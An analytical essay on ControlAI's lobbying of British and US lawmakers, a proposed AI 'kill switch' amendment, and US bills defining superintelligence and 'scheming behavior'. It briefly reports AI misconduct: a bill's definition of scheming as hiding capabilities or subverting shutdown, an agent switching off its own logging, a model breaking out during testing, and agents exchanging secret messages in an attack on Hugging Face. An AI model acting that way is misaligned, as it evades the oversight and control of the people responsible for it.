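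The last sentence asks the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour members were therefore asking their own party's government to do what it had already promised. ControlAI wanted much more. In the comments on García Martínez's first report, Wasil asked which policies she proposed. She described a regulator that would license the training of any model above 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act, and could prohibit superintelligence. Cloud companies would need a licence for computing capacity above 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is a thousandth of the capacity threshold in Biden's order, and a cluster of that size would take about three years at full speed to reach the training threshold.

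The statement includes none of this. According to García Martínez, ControlAI turned more directly to prohibition as members came to understand the problem. I see nothing dishonest in this, because the group published its proposals and would explain them to anyone who asked. But ControlAI also asked for $15 first, so its success is some evidence for the position of the people who replied to Leahy and Alfour.

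Nobody knows how many signatures ControlAI lost by using the word "extinction". To find out, it could have shown a randomly chosen half of the members a version without the first sentence and compared how many signed each version. If a third had signed with the word and two thirds without it, the staffers' instinct would have been sound even though their prediction was wrong. ControlAI might have kept the word anyway, because it wants members to know about extinction and would value a signature on a vaguer statement less.

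### How much the signatures show

All the figures come from the campaign and cover only people who agreed to a meeting. Miotti writes that ControlAI approached every British lawmaker. Well over 1,500 people sit in Parliament and the devolved legislatures, so García Martínez had met fewer than one in ten of them by February 2026.

Her account also suggests that her briefings cannot explain all of the later growth. One in three of the 70 parliamentarians she had briefed is about 23 signatures. Over the next nine months she briefed roughly 56 more, but the campaign gained more than 75 supporters. Even if all 56 had signed, about 20 supporters must have come from elsewhere, such as her colleagues' meetings or members she had briefed earlier. She says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50, and then supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings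 became easier to get. Signing in 2026 therefore took less nerve than being among the first, because the list already included familiar names.

The news also helped. García Martínez mentions the visible speed of AI's progress and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some members doubt that existing laws were adequate. Both would make a member more willing to sign a call for regulation, though neither has much to do with extinction.

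A sceptical reader of Alfour's 2026 essay counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters it reported, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The reader searched for what five of them had said about AI and found that one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found nothing, or only comments on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. In the same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harm that chatbots can do, which drew no comparable attention. The reader was equally unimpressed by the House of Lords' two debates on superintelligence in January, because it debates several subjects every day.

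The fullest defence of the campaign is an assessment posted on the EA Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, and report that about 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians ControlAI met went on to sign. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. They also invite criticism.

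They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest, though the ranking depends on what one counts. The table below counts only supporters at Westminster and includes the three comparisons that seem most informative. ControlAI has a range because the sources use different start dates. lgonza counts sixteen months from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024.

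| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Supporters per year | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 | 120–150 staff; about 200,000 people wrote to MPs; members only had to sign a motion |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU (2011) | 87 MPs in a year | 87 | 61% of the public already agreed |
| ControlAI (2024) | 93 MPs and peers | 56–70 | About three people giving briefings; few members had heard of the problem |
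| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 MPs and peers in 5.5 years | 45 | Parliament had already passed a climate law |

ControlAI ranks third of the four by this measure, but it did so with three people and a subject that most members had never considered, which seems to me a real achievement in recruitment. The Big Ask also led to an Act of Parliament within three and a half years, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, as lgonza acknowledges.

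Backbenchers and peers can't do much unless ministers agree with them. According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. The assessment calls this comparison unfair because ControlAI targeted Parliament while the companies targeted ministers. But ministers write most of Britain's laws, so the companies probably chose the better target.

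Alfour's essay treats persuasion as the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive and only need to be told about the danger. One reader objected that politics has "fake and real" actions. Information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, the reader argued, but passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires lawmakers who accept the whole argument. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder than the last. ControlAI's supporters attempted a harder action in March 2026.

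### A "kill switch" in a cybersecurity bill

On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one independent, and Ben Lake, the only MP in the sceptic's small sample who had spoken about superintelligence.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, published on UK Parliament's website, would have let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The amendment used that term for a reasonable likelihood of large-scale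 disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life". Unlike California's law, it did not specify a number of deaths.

The draft would require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The minister would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days, and in some cases an operator could challenge the action in the High Court. These practical details make the draft much closer than the statement to something an official could use.

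The amendment does not contain the word "extinction". It mentions "superintelligent AI" only in a list of subjects for a report that the minister would publish every six months. Miotti told followers on X that the amendment would also help if somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text hardly supports that, because it allows a shutdown only if an AI system "made available" to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services has already compromised a network. A model still in a laboratory would not meet that condition, and a model that broke out during testing, as OpenAI's did that summer, might not either. The campaign had insisted on naming the worst outcome, but the clause it helped write covers cybersecurity emergencies because it amends a cybersecurity bill.

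MPs debated the bill on 16 June but did not vote on Sobel's amendment. They voted on three others and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's amendment.

The idea came back there in September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Andy Burnham's government rejected it within days, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). That is largely true as a matter of engineering, because a model may be running in both Slough and Virginia, and a minister in London can close only the data centre in Slough. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, because some emergencies would depend on computers in Britain.

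A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in a letter to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government said that this was not the right approach either (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter helps to answer the sceptic because its signatories asked for something their government opposed, which is harder than acknowledging what scientists have said.

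In October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. ControlAI's supporters had been asking for AI powers in this bill for seven months, so they may have had some influence. But Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had given ministers their own reasons to act, and the government chose inspection powers rather than a switch.

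### Asking Congress for a ban

ControlAI also uses this approach in Washington, where Leahy now runs its American work. According to its own summary, the group has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that every country should prohibit it. It refuses to support measures that it says would leave that risk in place, such as a moratorium on data centres.

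By lgonza's count, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. In Britain, García Martínez could ask most of the people she met to sign for themselves. A congressional staffer can't sign for the member, so García Martínez's short phrases should be most useful here, where the argument has to remain persuasive when the staffer repeats it.

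ControlAI's summary gives the number of briefings and the 195,000 messages it has helped citizens send to their representatives, but not how many of the members it briefed agreed to support a ban. ControlAI may have had a better reception than the Center for AI Policy because it had a list of British lawmakers to show. Without a figure like García Martínez's one in three, the number of meetings mainly shows that congressional offices will still meet people who say "extinction".

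## "Superintelligence" in bills and official speech

In 2023 Guest advised people to avoid the word "superintelligence" because many listeners would find it weird. By the autumn of 2026 two bills in Congress defined the word, one of them to ban the technology, and President Trump had announced that the US government would use the word for all kinds of AI.

### A Senate bill with "scheming" in it

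In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics:

- it can work on its own for long stretches, in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
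- it may be able to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

On the forums, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The second condition requires only that AI match people at most tasks, which is closer to what many people call AGI. But the third condition makes danger part of the definition, as Anderljung and colleagues had done with "frontier AI". The definition would exclude a machine smarter than any human if it could not alter itself.

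The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding "true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert a shutdown. California's drafters had avoided saying that software has objectives. Hawley and Blumenthal could be less careful, because their bill would not punish anyone for a model's scheming. The term describes what government testers should look for, much as "power-seeking" does in the EU's code.

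Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven alternatives. One is pursuing goals "different from those intended", which is misalignment in plain English. Another is deviating from rules set by an operator, which would cover a shop's chatbot that offered a discount the shop had forbidden. Only the last mentions harm to humanity. The agent that switched off its own logging would clearly qualify, without proof of an injury or an increased risk of disaster.

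That breadth would burden companies less than it seems to. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard for a model to pass, so a company could take part, receive a report documenting extensive scheming, and release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't require companies to report incidents. The programme would estimate how likely incidents were and, within 360 days, recommend permanent rules to Congress. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

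### The ban and the compromise

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can either "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

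Suppose a company sells a model that does most office work as well as a good employee but loses track after a few hours and cannot modify itself. Hawley and Blumenthal would not call it superintelligence, and neither would a forum reader. But it would qualify under the first definition in the Sanders summary, and a federal agency would supervise its destruction. Some models already on sale in September 2026 arguably came close. The second definition better fits what forum readers fear, since it depends on what a system could do to people rather than on how it compares with an office worker.

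Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the first definition covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If the drafters removed the word "match", they made the ban much narrower, though the reporter may just have shortened the phrase. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Models can already deceive people, so the ban's scope would depend greatly on how the new Department of Artificial Intelligence interpreted that item. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to "medical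 breakthroughs".

The third bill does not use the word "superintelligence". In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the House bill with the licensed private auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill defines the same terms as the state laws, such as "frontier model" and "critical safety incident". It still covers loss of control, which a set of questions and answers from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists after hacking and weapons among the catastrophic risks that auditors would assess.

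| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar | Trahan–Obernolte draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | "Artificial superintelligence", "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior" | "Artificial superintelligence" and its "precursor characteristics" | "Frontier model", "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" |
| Before release | Join a federal testing programme | Wait for new federal rules, then get approval | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
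| Superintelligence | Study it and propose options | Ban it and destroy any that exists | Not a defined term |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Up to $1 million a day |

Many safety groups rejected the draft with the mildest language because it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on loss of control but opposed that clause, Roll Call (2026) reported in June. In *The Flood*, Leicht criticized the advertisements that another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran against Trahan. The advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules, and one ended with a vigil for dead children. Leicht thought the draft's safety gains were real, and that any AI bill needing 60 votes in the Senate would require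 a case for safety "available in all languages", so that every member could explain it at home.

Steinhauser did not endorse the ban either. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". An organisation can talk about superintelligence without wanting to prohibit it. Strong language in a bill also doesn't guarantee binding requirements. On the day Sanders announced his ban, two other members introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which, as Common Dreams pointed out, would produce only voluntary guidelines.

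The Trahan–Obernolte draft would require outside fellows who work on AI for a federal agency to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions". This rule addresses some of the earlier complaints about the fellows Open Philanthropy paid for.

### A false god

In early September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has followed AI for 35 years, tried one of Leicht's other languages in a talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. Hawley and several members of the Trump administration also spoke at the conference.

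Miller began with the risk of extinction. He explained p(doom), put his own above 50%, and compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. But he had found that many people are oddly unmoved by extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived: education, work, marriage and religion. He described AI systems as immigrants who would take American jobs and never assimilate, and asked why people who wanted secure borders had left digital borders open. He called superintelligence a "false god" and said its builders had "a god-shaped hole in their souls". He wanted conservatives to call it evil as well as risky, and to shut down its development worldwide.

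He defined superintelligence as the forums do, as AI vastly smarter than all the humans who have ever lived. Several of his examples had little to do with that. Students were already cheating with ordinary chatbots, and an AI girlfriend doesn't require superintelligence. These examples gave the audience something familiar to be angry about, but someone persuaded by them might be content with rules for schools and companion apps.

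A reader of the text later asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and thought it "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to talk as if he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, now called himself an agnostic, and did not object to screening embryos, but thought atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people. He was as direct about the risk itself as anyone in this history, giving his number and asking for what he wanted. The religious passages are harder to defend, because listeners could easily have taken him for a believer.

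In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The statement too used "superintelligence" in the forums' sense. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, the former Democratic official who had praised Christiano's appointment. By March 2026 a bill had cited the statement. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed it among the warnings in its opening findings, and would have stopped the construction of data centres until Congress passed safety laws.

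Members of Congress also expressed fear of AI without using the word "superintelligence". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to pay for safety research.

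Most of the other worries were more immediate. Members asked about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, and the energy AI uses. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that a model might refuse to let American forces kill someone because it judged the action immoral. A forum reader would recognise that as a question about whose intentions a system should follow, although McGuire was worried about a system being too scrupulous. Nobody quoted in the account says "superintelligence" or "alignment".

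### Trump renames AI

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now say "super" instead of "artificial". *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) reports that he and the White House had already polled the public online about a new name. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake and the new term was "much more accurate". RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026) groups the change with other renamings, including the Gulf of America and, since August, Lake America (formerly Lake Ontario).

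Trump meant AI in general. If federal documents follow the instruction literally, they will call even software that reads postcodes "super intelligence", and the government will have no obvious word left for the systems that Hawley and Sanders want to prevent. This would not change what the bills cover, because a statute's own definition decides that. But in conversation, a staffer who hears a visitor ask for a ban on superintelligence may now think the visitor wants to ban AI. Toner had expected the word to stay useful for now, but it was already becoming ambiguous.

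In the speech, Trump also rejected the warnings that usually come with the word "superintelligence." He compared people who say AI will kill everyone to people who warn about climate change, and refused any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. Miller had also discussed a race with China, but concluded that only the superintelligence would win. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed.

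Twelve days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that he chose Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among others, to lead it. It is meant to keep the United States ahead in a technology that Trump ranked above the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He also said the force would protect American lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he gave it no specific powers. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A body with that remit could take up loss of control, and an intelligence chief might well want to, but the name is not evidence that it will.

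### Keeping humans in control

The new name soon appeared in diplomacy. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI. Axios then reported that they had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a channel for AI incidents. The term again seems to have meant AI, and an incident channel would be useful whatever officials called the technology.

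Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

Bessent's version of human control is much narrower than the forums'. An officer could approve every strike an AI system proposed, as the agreement would require, even if nobody could correct the system or shut it down. China's version is broad enough to include the forums' worry, but it is one phrase, with no explanation of how anyone would keep control.

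Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, came closest to the old argument. In late November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. This is recursive self-improvement, which is usually why forum writers expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Two months before his warning, his government had turned down the proposal to ban superintelligence. He evidently accepted at least part of the argument about the danger, but not ControlAI's solution. He also used the word "superintelligence" less often than Trump in official speeches.

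### Why officials changed

Advocates can point to their own work as an explanation for the language in these bills. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill came out more than six months before Mythos and ten months before the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face, so neither could have prompted it. "Scheming" was a researchers' term in 2025, and whoever put it in the bill had read the research or talked to someone who had. The moratorium bill cites the 2025 statement.

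The Sanders summary shows a more ordinary route, the reuse of existing text. Its first definition repeats nine consecutive words from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as well as that bill's clause about AI that someone could "easily" modify. Either Sanders's staff copied a Republican's text or both offices used the same outside draft. If Sanders's staff copied it, advocates may have shaped both bills through one successful contact with Hawley's office in 2025, with no further work on the second.

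Companies had been using the word too. In 2025, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", using the word for a product rather than a catastrophe. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, describes the president's new name as "borrowed from the labs". Trump's talk of winning resembles the companies' usage much more than the advocates'. He met the heads of the largest AI companies shortly before he announced the Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). But he had chosen the name before that meeting, saying it sounded better and was more accurate.

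Models' capabilities also mattered. At the April roundtable, many members worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced. The incidents came later. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justifies the ban by citing the attack on Hugging Face and quotes the agents' secret messages, including "We should obey collective". It also quotes old promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Hawley wrote to OpenAI about "AI models going rogue". Sanders had already cited catastrophic risks in March, so the incidents cannot account for his concern, but they may explain why he moved from seeking to pause data centres to seeking to ban a kind of AI.

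Coxon's resignation fits several of these explanations. People close to talks between Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune said the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Coxon was a company insider making an advocate's argument, weeks after an incident that made the argument easier to believe. On 9 September, OpenAI was itself urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation.

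The date when each member of Congress first used "superintelligence" would help separate these causes. A researcher could find it in the Congressional Record and committee transcripts, and note whether the member meant uncontrollable machines, a prize to win, or simply AI. A jump among members of both parties in April 2026 would suggest that Mythos was the cause, and one in late July would suggest Hugging Face was. If members picked up the word from companies, they should mostly talk about winning, and start soon after meeting executives. The count would have to stop on 22 September, because after that a member might only be following the president's new style.

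Other evidence would be needed to show that advocacy influenced this language. ControlAI knows which congressional offices it has briefed and when. If members from those offices began to use "superintelligence" sooner than similar members it had not reached, that would be some evidence of its influence, but limited evidence, because offices that accept such a meeting are probably already more interested. Approaching offices in random order would largely solve that problem. Early drafts of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or the emails attached to them, could show who suggested "scheming".
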